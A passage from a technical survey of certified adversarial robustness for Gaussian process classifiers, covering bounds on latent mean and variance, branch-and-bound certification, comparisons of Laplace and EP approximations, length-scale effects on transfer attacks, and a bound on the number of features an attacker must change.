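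At any fixed variance, this probability rises with the mean, so its lowest value lies on the edge where the mean is m_lo. Along that edge, more variance moves the probability towards one half. If m_lo is positive, the probability starts above one half and more variance lowers it, so the worst case is v_hi. If m_lo is negative, more variance raises the probability, and the worst case is v_lo. The highest probability follows by the same reasoning:

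| Bound on the class probability | Mean to use | Variance if that mean is positive | Variance if that mean is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | m_lo | v_hi | v_lo |
| Upper | m_hi | v_lo | v_hi |

In the two-point model on the box [0.3, 0.7], the mean ranges from 0.366 to 0.747 and the variance from 0.156 to 0.341. The probability of class +1 is therefore at least

Φ(0.366/√1.341) = Φ(0.316), or about 0.62

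and at most Φ(0.747/√1.156), or about 0.76. Since 0.62 is above one half, the decision is +1 everywhere in the box. The slightly looser limits from the lines and programmes of the previous section barely change the result, giving 0.622 instead of 0.624 at the bottom and 0.761 instead of 0.756 at the top.

These corners correspond to real inputs here because the mean is lowest and the variance highest at the same point, 0.3. In general, these extremes occur at different inputs, and the probability bound is then loose even if the limits on the mean and variance are exact.

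The sign of the latent mean determines a two-class classifier's decision, so a defender who wants to certify only the decision can skip the variance bounds, which take most of the computation.

### Other link functions and more classes

Patanè and colleagues prove that the corner rule also holds for the logistic link. Two latent values at equal distances above and below the mean are equally likely, and more variance moves them further apart by equal amounts. If the mean is positive, the lower value is nearer to zero, where the logistic curve is steepest, so the class probability at the lower value falls by more than the probability at the upper value rises, and the average goes down. The defender then only has to compute one numerical integral at each of the two corners.

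For other increasing link functions, Blaas and colleagues cut the latent axis into slices. In each slice, they multiply the link's lowest value by the smallest possible chance that the latent value falls there, and the sum of these products is a lower bound on the class probability. On the box [0.3, 0.7], two slices that meet at zero give a bound of 0.37 for the probit link. Four slices, divided where the link equals 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, give a looser bound of 0.35. The method uses a separate worst-case mean and variance for each slice, and no single input can have all of them at once. The bound approaches the true value only if the box shrinks as the number of slices grows. For a tolerance of 0.01, the convergence proof uses 200 slices and a box so small that the mean and variance hardly change within it.

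A classifier with several classes has one latent function per class, so the slices become boxes in the space of latent values. The usual link is the softmax function, which gives a class its lowest probability in a box when its own latent value is at its minimum and all the others are at their maximum. A product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities bounds the chance that the latent values fall in the box. With a tolerance of 0.01, there are on the order of a million latent boxes for three classes and 10²⁰ for ten.

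Blaas and colleagues mention that one can reduce computation by training a two-class classifier for each class to separate it from the rest. The corner rule then applies to each classifier, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of classes.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, Patanè and colleagues refine them with branch and bound, a standard way to search for the lowest value of a function. To find the lowest class probability, the algorithm keeps a list of boxes that starts with the whole region, and repeats these steps:

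1. Take the box with the smallest lower bound, since the lowest probability is most likely to be there.
2. Bound the latent mean and variance over that box, and use the corner rule to get a lower bound on the class probability.
3. Run the classifier on a few real inputs in the box. The lowest probability in the region cannot be higher than any value found this way.
4. Update the overall result. The smallest lower bound among all boxes is a lower bound for the region, and the lowest probability found at a real input is an upper bound on the minimum.
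5. Discard any box whose lower bound is above the lowest probability found so far, because the minimum cannot be inside it.
6. Stop if the two overall bounds are within the chosen tolerance. Otherwise, cut the box in half along one feature and put both halves on the list.

The choice of inputs in the third step affects the speed of the search. Computing the limits on the mean and variance already produces four inputs where the mean or variance is likely to be extreme, so Patanè and colleagues test those. Finding the highest class probability requires a second search with the roles of the bounds reversed.

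The published pseudocode removes a box from the list once its own two bounds are within the tolerance of each other. An implementation still has to count that box's lower bound in the fourth step. Otherwise, the overall lower bound could rise above the true minimum, and the method could certify a decision that an attacker can change.

A defender who only needs to know whether the decision is robust can stop the search earlier. If every remaining box has a lower bound above one half, the decision is certified. If any tested input has a probability below one half, that input is an adversarial example. The search stays undecided only if the true minimum is within the tolerance of one half.

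Branch and bound therefore also works as an attack, and a misleading gradient can't misdirect it. In the two-point model, GPFGS fails from x = 1.8 with a budget of 2 because the slope points right. Branch and bound would search the whole box [−0.2, 3.8]. Within that box, the kernel value with the training point at −1 is highest at −0.2, so that input is a natural one to test, and the decision there is −1.

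### A box that needs splitting

Suppose an attacker can reach any input in the box [0.1, 2.5] of the two-point model, and the defender bounds each kernel value separately. The training point at +1 lies inside the box, so its kernel value can be as high as 1, and it falls to 0.325 at the far end, 2.5. The kernel value with the training point at −1 is highest at 0.1, where it is 0.546. The latent mean is therefore at least

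1.037 × (0.325 − 0.546) = −0.23

which certifies nothing. No input in the box has a mean this low, because the bound combines one kernel value at 2.5 with another at 0.1.

Cutting the box at its midpoint, 1.3, removes most of this conflict. In the left half, both worst cases occur at 0.1, and the mean is at least 1.037 × (0.667 − 0.546) = 0.125. In the right half, the kernel value with the point at −1 is at most 0.071, so the mean is at least 1.037 × (0.325 − 0.071) = 0.263. Both lower bounds are positive, so the decision is +1 throughout the original box.

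The table adds the class probabilities, allowing the latent variance to be anything from 0 to its prior value of 1. The tested inputs are the two ends of each box.

| Box | Lower limit on the mean | Lower bound on the probability | Lowest probability at a tested input |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 2.5] | −0.230 | 0.409 | 0.542 |
| [0.1, 1.3] | 0.125 | 0.535 | 0.542 |
| [1.3, 2.5] | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.596 |

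In the first row, the mean is negative, so the corner rule uses a variance of 0. A variance of 1 would give 0.436, which is not a valid bound. In the other rows, the mean is positive, so the rule uses a variance of 1.

After the split, the algorithm can discard the right half, since its lower bound of 0.574 is above the probability of 0.542 found at the input 0.1. The lowest probability must be between 0.535 and 0.542, and the search stops because this gap is smaller than the tolerance of 0.01.

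Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. The tangents and chords of the previous section show that the mean is at least 0.118 over all of [0.1, 2.5], which certifies the decision at once. They take slightly more computation per box but require fewer boxes.

### Why the search ends

The convergence proof requires that the lower bound for a box never exceed the true minimum there, and that the gap between the lower bound and a tested value shrink to zero as the box shrinks. The second condition holds because the bounds on the mean and variance converge to the exact values on small boxes, and the class probability changes smoothly with both.

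For any positive tolerance the defender chooses, there is then a box size below which every box's gap is within that tolerance. The algorithm never needs to split a box of that size, and only finitely many such boxes fit in the region, so it stops after finitely many splits.

This argument assumes that repeated splitting makes boxes small in every direction. Patanè and colleagues choose the feature to split at random, which works with probability 1 but could in principle split the same feature forever. Tang, Kudva and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization*, avoid this by always halving the longest side.

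The result is valid no matter when the search stops, because the boxes on the list and the discarded boxes always cover the whole region together, and each has a correct lower bound. Stopping early can leave the certified range too wide to settle the decision, but it can't produce a false certificate. The only exception is numerical error, so Tang and colleagues state their guarantee up to the tolerances of the solver used on each box.

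### What the search costs

Bounding the latent mean over a box takes one pass through the training points. Bounding the variance is much harder. With N training points and d features, the quadratic programme for its upper limit has d + 2N + Nd variables, and the work grows with the cube of that number. For 1,000 training images of 14 by 14 pixels, that is about 198,000 variables. The lower limit requires 2N + 1 linear programmes, or 2,001 for these images, and the work for each grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 2.5. Blaas and colleagues set up both problems with d + N variables, or 1,196 for the same images.

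The number of boxes is a bigger obstacle, because in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of features the attacker can change. Halving the range of each feature three times gives about 33,000 boxes for five features, about a billion for ten, and around 10¹⁷⁷ for all 196 pixels. Discarding boxes early avoids most of this work on easy problems, but is not guaranteed to do so on hard ones.

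Blaas and colleagues timed certification on a laptop for a classifier of 3s and 8s, averaging over 50 test images. The attacker could change between one and ten pixels, selected by an algorithm that finds distinctive image patches, and the tolerance was 0.025. With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds beyond seven pixels. With changes of up to 0.125, ten pixels still took only a few seconds. For five pixels, even a tolerance of 0.01 took less than 2 seconds. These times are practical, but the certificates cover only attacks confined to the selected pixels.

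### A faster search for the latent mean

Tang and colleagues developed PALM-Mean, a faster branch and bound for the latent mean. They designed it for engineers who want to find the input with the lowest predicted value, such as the best settings for a chemical reaction. The latent mean of a two-class classifier has the same form as that predicted value, so the method could also certify decisions.

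Most training points are too far from any small box to affect the mean much there. PALM-Mean calculates the largest contribution each point could make to the mean in the current box. For points whose largest contribution is below 0.01, it uses the simple kernel interval from the example above. For the others, it uses piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds on the kernel, which fit the curve more closely than a single tangent and chord. It also keeps the exact relation between the input and its distance to each of these points. Each box then takes longer to solve, but the bounds are tighter and the search needs far fewer boxes.

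On a reaction model with 78 data points and four inputs, PALM-Mean needed 110 boxes and 34 seconds on one processor core. SCIP, a general-purpose solver, needed 66,222 boxes and 107 seconds. Two other solvers, MAiNGO and BARON, had not finished after 10 minutes. On a test function with two inputs, PALM-Mean solved every problem with up to 1,500 training points within 10 minutes.

Models with more inputs remain difficult. Tang and colleagues tested up to ten inputs, but the search took 18 minutes on 16 cores for a 3D-printing model with only four inputs and 100 data points. On one core, it had not finished after an hour. A certificate might take less time, because the search can stop once every box has a positive lower limit, without locating the minimum precisely. Tang and colleagues did not compare PALM-Mean with the method of Patanè and colleagues.

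The threshold of 0.01 would need adjusting for some classifiers. In the 3-versus-8 classifier of Grosse and colleagues, latent means were around 10⁻⁸, so a single training point might never contribute as much as 0.01. The bounds would still be valid, but PALM-Mean would use only the simple intervals.

PALM-Mean does not bound the variance, which contains a term for every pair of training points. Tang and colleagues leave that bound to future work. To guarantee a level of confidence, a defender still has to use the older programmes to bound the variance.

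### What a hybrid network would require

For a hybrid network, the defender first bounds the features over the allowed inputs, then applies the GP bounds to the resulting box in feature space. If the network in front of the two-point model is h(x) = 10x, inputs from 0.03 to 0.07 have features from 0.3 to 0.7, so the certificate for [0.3, 0.7] covers them. With a real network, the feature box usually includes combinations of features that no input produces, which makes the bounds looser.

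Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, did this for models of moving vehicles and other systems with two to five inputs. Over each box of inputs, they bounded every feature between two linear functions, computed the resulting box in feature space, and bounded the latent mean and variance over it. They used these bounds to bound the probability that a vehicle moves from one box to another, and then to find a way to steer it that avoids obstacles with a guaranteed probability.

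For a car with three inputs, they divided the space into about 20,000 boxes. The table gives the computing time in minutes.

| Model | Bounding the network | Bounding the GP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GP | – | 4,866 |
| Hybrid, each GP uses all features | 419 | 64 |
| Hybrid, each GP uses one feature | 419 | 9 |

The hybrids were faster overall, but bounding the network took most of their time and was the main reason their bounds were loose. Reed and colleagues saved time when splitting boxes by reusing the linear functions, since functions that enclose the features over a box also enclose them over each half.

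*Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) gives hybrids a different kind of guarantee, a limit on how far the prediction can be from the true function when the measurement noise is bounded. But this result is for regression and does not address class labels.

No one appears to have published a certificate for a hybrid image classifier like that of Bradshaw and colleagues. Its 100 inducing points would keep the GP programmes small, but its 784 input pixels are far too many to split one by one, so the defender would have to rely on bounds for the whole region. SNGP's theoretical limit on how much the network can stretch distances would give such a bound, but it is far too loose to help.

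The ten classes are less of a problem than the exponential cost of latent boxes suggests. The robustmax decision goes to the class whose latent value is most likely to be the highest. If the latent functions are independent, the chance that rival j beats the assigned class c is

Φ((m_j − m_c)/√(v_j + v_c))

The chance that any rival wins is at most the sum of these nine terms. If the sum stays below one half across the region, no attack within it can change the decision. For example, if every rival's mean is at least 3 below the predicted class's mean and the two variances never add up to more than 1, each term is at most 0.00135 and the sum is at most 0.012. This test needs one set of mean and variance limits per class, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes.

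## What certificates show about trained classifiers

Patanè and colleagues ran their branch and bound on four two-class tasks, using classifiers with an RBF kernel trained on about 1,000 samples each.

| Task | Features the attacker can change | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points in the plane | Both coordinates | 98 |
| Spam | All 11 remaining features | 93 |
| MNIST, 3 versus 8 | Selected pixels out of 196 | 98 |
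| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts versus shirts | Selected pixels out of 196 | 90 |

Patanè and colleagues repeatedly trained a linear classifier and dropped the least useful of the 57 spam features until accuracy began to fall, which left 11. An attacker gains nothing by changing the other 46, because they are no longer inputs to the classifier.

The image certificates cover much less, because they allow changes only to pixels in a few distinctive patches of each 14-by-14 image.

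### How much a gradient attack misses

For one test input from each task, Patanè and colleagues computed the certified range of the class probability over boxes of increasing size around the input. They also ran GPFGS, the one-step gradient attack, with a step equal to half the box's width. The attacked input always lies in the box, so its class probability must fall within the certified range. The distance between that probability and the end of the range shows how far the attack fell short of the worst case.

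The search found adversarial examples for all four inputs. In an earlier, similar comparison with two digits and no clothing, Blaas and colleagues found that GPFGS missed the adversarial examples for three of the four inputs. It failed on both digits even with a step as large as the whole brightness range.

Patanè and colleagues tested GPFGS and Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity attack. Both attacks often failed to find the worst case. GPFGS failed mainly in large boxes, where Carlini and Wagner's attack was more accurate, but their attack was sometimes less accurate than GPFGS in small boxes.

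On the synthetic data, the gradient at the chosen point leads away from the decision boundary, as it does at x = 1.8 in the two-point model. The spam classifier is almost linear around the chosen email, so a single gradient step works well there. Part of the shortfall in large boxes arises because GPFGS always takes the full step. An attacker could easily fix that part by trying several step sizes and keeping the best result, since a large box contains all the smaller ones. This would not help where the gradient points in the wrong direction.

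These comparisons show that a gradient attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist, but they cover only four selected inputs, so they can't show how often this happens. Blaas and colleagues stopped training the kernel's parameters after only 10 to 40 evaluations of the marginal likelihood, so their classifiers may have been easier to fool than fully trained ones.

The size of the box also matters. For the spam email, the boxes extended to only about 0.12 standard deviations per feature, enough to flip the label. For the images, the largest boxes let each selected pixel cross most of its brightness range, and changes that large can make one digit look like another.

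### Certified ranges under Laplace and EP

Patanè and colleagues compared whole classifiers by the width of the certified range, which is the upper bound on the class probability in the box minus the lower bound. They treated a narrower range as a sign of a more robust model. For each task, they averaged the width over 50 random test inputs, allowing each feature to change by up to 0.1.

On every task, classifiers trained with EP had narrower ranges than those trained with the Laplace approximation. On the synthetic points and on 3 versus 8, the EP ranges were about a fifth as wide. The difference was smallest on spam.

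Blaas and colleagues attribute this to EP's more accurate posterior. They measured how far each approximation was from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), their standard of accuracy.

| Task | Laplace, distance from HMC | EP, distance from HMC | Advantage of EP in range width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 1.04 | 0.14 | About 5 times narrower |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 | Smallest difference |
| 3 versus 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 | About 5 times narrower |

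The task where EP improved least on Laplace's posterior accuracy is also the one where the ranges narrowed least. However, the ranges narrowed by the same factor on the synthetic points, where EP was about seven times closer to HMC than Laplace was, and on the digits, where it was only 1.6 times closer. With three tasks, this is weak evidence that better posterior accuracy causes the narrower ranges.

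Training the kernel's parameters for longer also narrowed the ranges. Patanè and colleagues compared 10, 40 and 100 evaluations of the marginal likelihood, and found the same trend in a regression model that predicts 14 measures of water quality from 16 inputs. They contrast this with neural networks, where better accuracy has often come with less robustness, and see the trend as support for Carbone and colleagues' theorem on Bayesian averaging.

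### Why a narrow range can be unsafe

The width of the range is a questionable measure of robustness because it doesn't reflect where the range lies. A classifier that gives every input a probability close to one half has a very narrow range, but a tiny change can still flip its decisions. Grosse and colleagues used GPJM to attack such a classifier, which distinguished 3s from 8s. Its certified ranges would have had almost no width, yet the attack often succeeded.

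The two-point model shows the same problem with less extreme numbers. Over the box [0.1, 0.9], the probability of class +1 runs from 0.54 to 0.79, a range of 0.25, but the decision never changes. Dividing the latent mean by ten everywhere, without changing the variance, and enlarging the box to [−0.1, 1.1] gives probabilities from 0.496 to 0.535. This range is only 0.04 wide, but it crosses 0.5, so the decision changes within the box.

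This weakness does not explain EP's advantage, because Laplace is the method that pulls probabilities towards one half. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, call its predictions "overly cautious". With the same kernel parameters, EP's latent means were much larger than Laplace's, and the two sets of means were roughly linearly related. If predicting probabilities near one half were the main influence on the width of the ranges, Laplace would have had the narrower ranges.

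Probabilities close to 0 or 1 are a more plausible explanation. The probit link is steep where the probability is near one half and nearly flat near 0 and 1, so the same relative change in the latent value moves an extreme probability much less. For the digit image from Kuss and Rasmussen, Laplace gave a probability of about 18% and EP gave about 0.1%. With the probit link, these correspond to values of −0.92 and −3.09 for m/√(1 + v). If EP's value were this same multiple of Laplace's at every input, the two classifiers would make the same decisions everywhere.

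| Perturbation | Laplace range | Width | EP range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks both values by a tenth | 0.180 to 0.205 | 0.025 | 0.0010 to 0.0027 | 0.0017 |
| Moves both past zero to a fifth of their original size | 0.18 to 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.001 to 0.73 | 0.73 |

With the smaller perturbation, EP's range is about 15 times narrower than the other classifier's, although an attacker needs exactly the same change to flip either one. With the larger perturbation, EP's range is nearly twice as wide. EP's narrow ranges could therefore come from confident predictions that stay away from the decision boundary, even if the boundary is no harder to reach.

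It is unclear how much of the fivefold difference this explains. In the actual experiments, kernel parameters were chosen separately for each method, so the decision boundaries may have differed too. Still, on Kuss and Rasmussen's 3-versus-5 task, the two methods had nearly the same error rate, even though the vector of latent means at the training points had length 163 under Laplace and about 22,000 under EP. They also found that the two methods nearly agree when the kernel's signal variance is small, which may be why the difference on spam was so slight.

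A better comparison would use the share of test inputs with a certified decision at each perturbation size, or the size of the largest box that can be certified around each input. Patanè and colleagues report neither. Either would take less computation than the widths, because it requires no variance bounds.

### Sparse classifiers

Patanè and colleagues also measured range widths for sparse GPs. They trained EP classifiers on the digit and clothing tasks with 250 to 7,500 training images and 100 to 500 inducing points, and allowed changes of up to 0.15 per selected pixel. They compared three approximations:

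- DTC treats the latent values at the training points as fully determined by those at the inducing points.
- FIC keeps the variance that the inducing points leave unexplained, but treats it as independent from one training point to the next.
- VAR uses variational inference.

With FIC and VAR, more training images generally gave narrower ranges. VAR became numerically unstable beyond 2,500 images. The correction, a larger constant on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, widened the ranges again. With DTC, more training images made the ranges slightly wider for digits and had little effect for clothing.

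The number of inducing points had little effect on the widths. This helps a defender, because the bounds have to cover only the inducing points, and fewer points require less computation. The lower limit on the variance takes 201 linear programmes per box with 100 inducing points, compared with 1,001 with 500. Using fewer may reduce accuracy, since adding training or inducing points generally improved it, by about 2 percentage points in total on digits and 6 on clothing.

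These results have the same weakness as the Laplace comparison. More training data can make a classifier more confident, which narrows the range around inputs far from the boundary even if the boundary does not move.

### Finding the features that matter

Certified ranges can also show which features an attacker would want to change. For each feature, Patanè and colleagues compute the range when only that feature increases, by up to γ, and again when it only decreases. They subtract the second maximum from the first, do the same with the minima, and add the two differences. A positive total means that increasing the feature favours class +1.

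With a small γ, the total has the same sign as the gradient, but a larger γ can give the correct sign where the gradient is misleading. At x = 1.8 in the two-point model, the class probability falls as x increases, so the total for a small γ is negative. With γ = 3, the interval to the left reaches the region of class −1, and the total becomes +0.22, correctly indicating that higher values of x favour class +1 overall.

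On the synthetic data, LIME, a widely used tool for explaining a prediction by fitting a linear model around the input, placed class 1 in the opposite direction from its true one. The certified measure agreed with LIME for a small γ but gave the correct direction for γ = 2. On the spam data, where the classifier is close to linear, a local analysis was already correct.

Patanè and colleagues used LIME and the certified ranges to choose which pixels to change in six images from three-class digit and clothing tasks. In some cases, the attack guided by LIME had to change more than three times as many pixels to flip the label as the attack guided by the certified ranges. A defender who relied on LIME to estimate the smallest successful attack would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

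The adversarial digits often looked ambiguous. One altered 3 resembled an 8 in its upper half and a 3 in its lower half, so labelling it an 8 is understandable. The changes to the clothing images were mostly at the edge, where they mean little to a person. Certification covers both kinds of change in the same way, because it only concerns whether the decision stays the same.

### The length-scale changes which attacks work

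The length-scale determines how quickly the latent function can vary, so it is a natural setting to adjust for robustness. In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) fixed the length-scale before training and compared a short and a long value on eight two-class tasks. They chose values that gave similar accuracy, so that differences under attack would not simply reflect one classifier being less accurate.

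| Task | Training samples | Short length-scale | Accuracy (%) | Long length-scale | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files (Hidost) | 500 | 0.5 | 98.4 | 1.9 | 99.6 |
| Android malware (Drebin) | 750 | 0.5 | 94.0 | 1.9 | 94.8 |
| Spam | 500 | 0.3 | 91.7 | 5 | 90.2 |
| Forged banknotes | 500 | 0.3 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| MNIST, 9 versus 1 | 500 | 1 | 98.3 | 8 | 99.5 |
| MNIST, 3 versus 8 | 500 | 1 | 93.4 | 8 | 97.1 |
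| House numbers, 9 versus 1 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.5 | 16 | 87.6 |
| House numbers, 1 versus 0 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.7 | 16 | 88.7 |

All the attacks were transfer attacks. The attacker knew the data but not the target model, and used neural networks, a linear SVM and a substitute GP classifier to build adversarial examples. The attacks included FGSM, JSMA, GPFGS, GPJM and all three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

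Grosse and colleagues found that classifiers with the short length-scale usually got more of the attacked inputs right, especially under attacks that moved every feature by more than 0.01 in one step. They had expected the long length-scale to be more robust, because a flatter function needs a larger perturbation to change by the same amount. The long length-scale did do better against carefully optimised attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack. The caption of their plot states the reverse, but it is probably wrong, because the text gives the direction reported here several times and their explanation fits it.

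A small two-dimensional dataset illustrates the explanation. With a long length-scale, the classifier remains confident well beyond the training data, so a one-step attack that overshoots the other class still ends in a region with the wrong label. With a short length-scale, the latent mean returns to zero a short distance from the training data, but the decision boundary becomes ragged, and an optimised attack can find a small region of the wrong class close to the original input.

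This helps explain why a short length-scale seemed to protect so well against Han and Rubinstein's gradient descent, which failed because the target's gradient vanished. Carlini and Wagner's transferred examples do not depend on that gradient, so a short length-scale protects less against them.

Rejecting inputs with a latent mean of zero had no effect on classifiers with the long length-scale, whose latent mean rarely falls to zero. With the short length-scale, rejection improved the results or left them unchanged in all but two cases. Both exceptions were on the Hidost data, where most files belong to one class and the default label was often right. Rejection also removed many of the cases in which the long length-scale had seemed better, because those had depended on the default label too.

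With the short length-scale, however, rejection lowered accuracy on ordinary Drebin data from 94.0% to 54.4%. A drop this large would make rejection hard to use there, no matter how many attacks it caught.

The study doesn't show how well either classifier would withstand an attacker who targeted it directly and could choose the method that suits its length-scale. It also found a similar trade-off in privacy. A short length-scale generally made it easier to tell which data the classifier was trained on, while a long one made the length-scale itself easier to recover.

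### Fixed guarantees against learning

Grosse and colleagues also argue that a guarantee fixed before training conflicts with learning. They start from a classifier that no adversarial example can fool. It places a ball of the same radius around every training point, gives inputs inside a ball the label of the point at its centre, and rejects all other inputs. If all inputs within a ball belong to the same class as its centre, every label the classifier assigns is correct.

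A GP classifier behaves this way under two conditions. It has to reject any input whose latent mean is too close to zero, and no input may be similar to more than one training point. The second condition makes the kernel matrix the identity matrix, so the classifier treats the training points as unrelated and cannot use what they have in common.

The proof considers the case where training points do influence inputs jointly. It examines the input whose latent mean is furthest from zero among those outside all the balls. If that mean is beyond the rejection threshold, the classifier labels an input outside the balls, where the guarantee does not hold. Otherwise, the classifier labels only inputs inside the balls and does no better than the version that learned nothing.

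For example, suppose two training points of the same class lie at −1 and +1, and the classifier uses a noise-free RBF kernel with length-scale 1 and rejects inputs with a latent mean below 0.7. With only one of these points, the classifier would label inputs within a distance of 0.845 of it. The midpoint, 0, is outside both of these balls, but the two points together give it a latent mean of 1.07, so the classifier labels it. Generalisation requires labelling such inputs, and the labels are often correct, but the fixed balls can't guarantee that they are.

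Even the secure classifier depends on untampered training data. An attacker who can insert one training point with a false label controls the classifier's decision throughout the ball around that point.

The argument does not rule out the certificates of Patanè and colleagues. Their method starts from a trained classifier and tests a box around any chosen input, including inputs far from every training point. It can certify a large box around one input and fail to certify a small box around another, so the defender learns only after training how much protection each input has.

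## A bound for the whole input space when few features change

A certificate like Patanè and colleagues' covers small changes to every feature of one chosen input. Smith and colleagues' adversarial bound covers every possible input, but only for attacks that change a few features. It is a lower bound on the number of features an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other, no matter how far those features move. Smith and colleagues circulated the method in 2019 and published a revised version in *Machine Learning* in 2023.

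### Confident misclassification

Smith and colleagues want to rule out attacks that change a classifier's prediction for a traffic light from 99% red to 99% green. They don't count attacks that only push a prediction just past one half, because a self-driving car should stop if it gives the light a 55% chance of being green.

The method measures an attack by its l0 norm, the number of features it changes, on the assumption that real attackers usually control only part of the input. A sticker on a road sign, for example, changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone. The attacker may know everything about the classifier but cannot alter the training data, and must keep every feature within a fixed range, which the method scales to [0, 1].

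A certificate for a single input could cover such an attack with a box in which the chosen features take any value. But the defender does not know which features the attacker will choose, so each possible set needs its own box. For attacks that change three pixels, a single 475-pixel image would need about 17.7 million boxes.

The thresholds for "confident" are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the latent mean at the training points, so they shrink if the latent mean shrinks. If the thresholds were fixed probabilities such as 5% and 95%, a designer could make the classifier look perfectly robust by shrinking the latent mean everywhere until no input reached them.

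Only 5% of the training points lie beyond each of these thresholds, so the guarantee doesn't apply to about 90% of inputs that resemble the training data. A defender can move the thresholds closer together and repeat the calculation, but halving the gap cuts the guaranteed number of features to about half or less.

### How far one feature can move the latent mean

The RBF kernel is a product of one-feature kernels

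κ(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2ℓ²)

Suppose the attacker moves feature j from p to q. For training point i, let rᵢ be the product of the one-feature kernels over all the other features. Those features do not move, so rᵢ stays constant and the latent mean changes by

Σ tᵢ rᵢ [κ(q, xᵢ[j]) − κ(p, xᵢ[j])]

To get an upper limit, the method lets each training point have its own p and q, chosen to make its term as large as possible. For a positive weight, the best move starts as far as possible from xᵢ[j] and ends as close as possible. For a negative weight, it is the other way round. Both cases give the same expression:

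change in latent mean ≤ Σ βᵢ rᵢ

βᵢ = |tᵢ| × (κ at the nearest allowed value − κ at the furthest allowed value)

In a two-feature version of the two-point model, each feature runs from −1 to 1. One training point is at (−1, −1) with class −1 and the other is at (1, 1) with class +1. The length-scale is still 1 and the noise variance is still 0.1. The weights are then ±0.924 and the latent mean at the training points is ±0.908. With these two points as the confident examples, the attacker has to raise the mean by 1.815.

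For either feature, the nearest allowed value is at distance 0 from each training point and the furthest is at distance 2, so both βᵢ are 0.924 × (1 − 0.135) = 0.799.

### Bounding the sum over the other features

The method still has to find the largest value that Σ βᵢ rᵢ can take as the other features vary. This is a sum of smooth bumps, one for each training point. Smith and colleagues evaluate it on a regular grid and then allow for a higher peak between the grid points. They prove that the worst case has all the bumps stacked on a single spot midway between grid points. With n other features and grid spacing s, the true maximum is therefore at most the largest grid value multiplied by

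exp(n s²/8ℓ²)

In the example, only one other feature remains, and the sum reaches its maximum of 0.970 when that feature is 0. A grid with spacing 0.5 includes this point, and the correction raises the limit to 1.00. Changing one feature to move from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) takes the latent mean from −0.485 to +0.485, so the uncorrected limit of 0.970 is exact here. This change flips the label, but the classifier is not confident at either point.

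A grid over hundreds of features would be too large to search. The method therefore projects the training points onto a few principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and searches a grid in that smaller space. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so it never lowers a kernel value. If all the weights are positive, an upper bound on the projected sum is therefore also an upper bound on the original sum.

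### Several features and the gap

Each one-feature limit holds from any starting point in the domain, including inputs that the attacker has already altered. The limits for several features can therefore simply be added. The method sorts them from largest to smallest and adds them up until the total reaches the gap between the thresholds. The number of features in that total is the adversarial bound. (The lemma in the journal states this rule wrongly, but its proof has it right.)

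In the example, changing one feature can raise the mean by at most 1.00, which is less than the gap of 1.815, and changing two can raise it by at most 2.00. The attacker therefore has to change both features.

Adding the limits for individual features can overestimate their combined effect, because different features may matter most at different inputs. Considering several features jointly would give a tighter bound, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of features.

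### Slicing the domain

The bound can be far too high because it uses a separate start and end for each training point. Smith and colleagues give the example of four bumps of height 1 in a row, with little overlap. Moving along the row can raise the latent mean by only about 1, but the bound adds the rises of all four bumps and gives 4.

The method reduces this error by cutting the feature's range into slices and bounding each possible path separately. A path that starts in the first slice and ends in the third must cross all of the second, so the second slice's two edges determine each training point's contribution there. With three slices, the limit for this path falls below 1.5. The method repeats the calculation for every run of neighbouring slices and keeps the highest result.

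Crossing a slice can lower a training point's term, which makes some weights negative, but the projection argument works only with positive weights. The method therefore pairs each negative bump with the nearest positive one and replaces both with a single positive bump, centred on the peak of their sum and as high as that peak. Smith and colleagues prove that the new bump is never lower than the sum it replaces. Setting the negative weights to zero would also give a valid bound, but a looser one.

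### The algorithm and its cost

The full procedure is:

1. Train the classifier with the Laplace approximation and compute the weights, using inducing points if desired.
2. Choose a feature and cut its range into slices. For each slice and training point, compute the largest gain if the path starts there, ends there, crosses the slice or stays inside it.
3. For each run of neighbouring slices, add up the gains, merge the negative bumps into positive ones, project the points and search the grid.
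4. Repeat the calculation for movement in the opposite direction, and keep the largest limit for this feature.
5. After doing this for every feature, add the limits in descending order until they reach the gap.

The work grows in proportion to the number of features and with the square of the number of slices. With 100 slices, there are 5,050 runs to check for each feature and direction. To save time, Smith and colleagues start with a few slices and use finer ones only where the limit is highest.

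On credit application data, one slice gave a limit of 2.48 on how much the most influential feature could change the mean. This exceeded the gap of 2.13, so the method could not guarantee any protection. Six slices lowered the limit to 2.08, which guaranteed that an attacker needs to change at least two features. With 100 slices, the limit was 1.88 and the computing time had risen from 49 to 335 seconds. The limit for the two most influential features together was still 3.68, so more slices were unlikely to raise the guarantee to three features.

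Finer slices made a larger difference in an example with digits shrunk to 3 by 3 pixels, from the 2019 preprint. The finer slices lowered the one-pixel limit from 0.988 to 0.509, just below the gap of 0.532.

### Comparison with logistic regression

Smith and colleagues compared the GP classifier with logistic regression, a linear classifier. The synthetic task has three clusters along a diagonal, which no linear classifier can separate. The table gives the smallest number of features that an attacker might need to change. A value of 1 is no guarantee, since every attack changes at least one feature.

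| Task | Features | GP accuracy (%) | GP bound | Logistic regression bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 versus 5 | 43 | Over 80 | 3 | 2 |
| Synthetic clusters | 8 | 96 | 2 | – |
| Credit applications | 14 | – | 3 | 1 |
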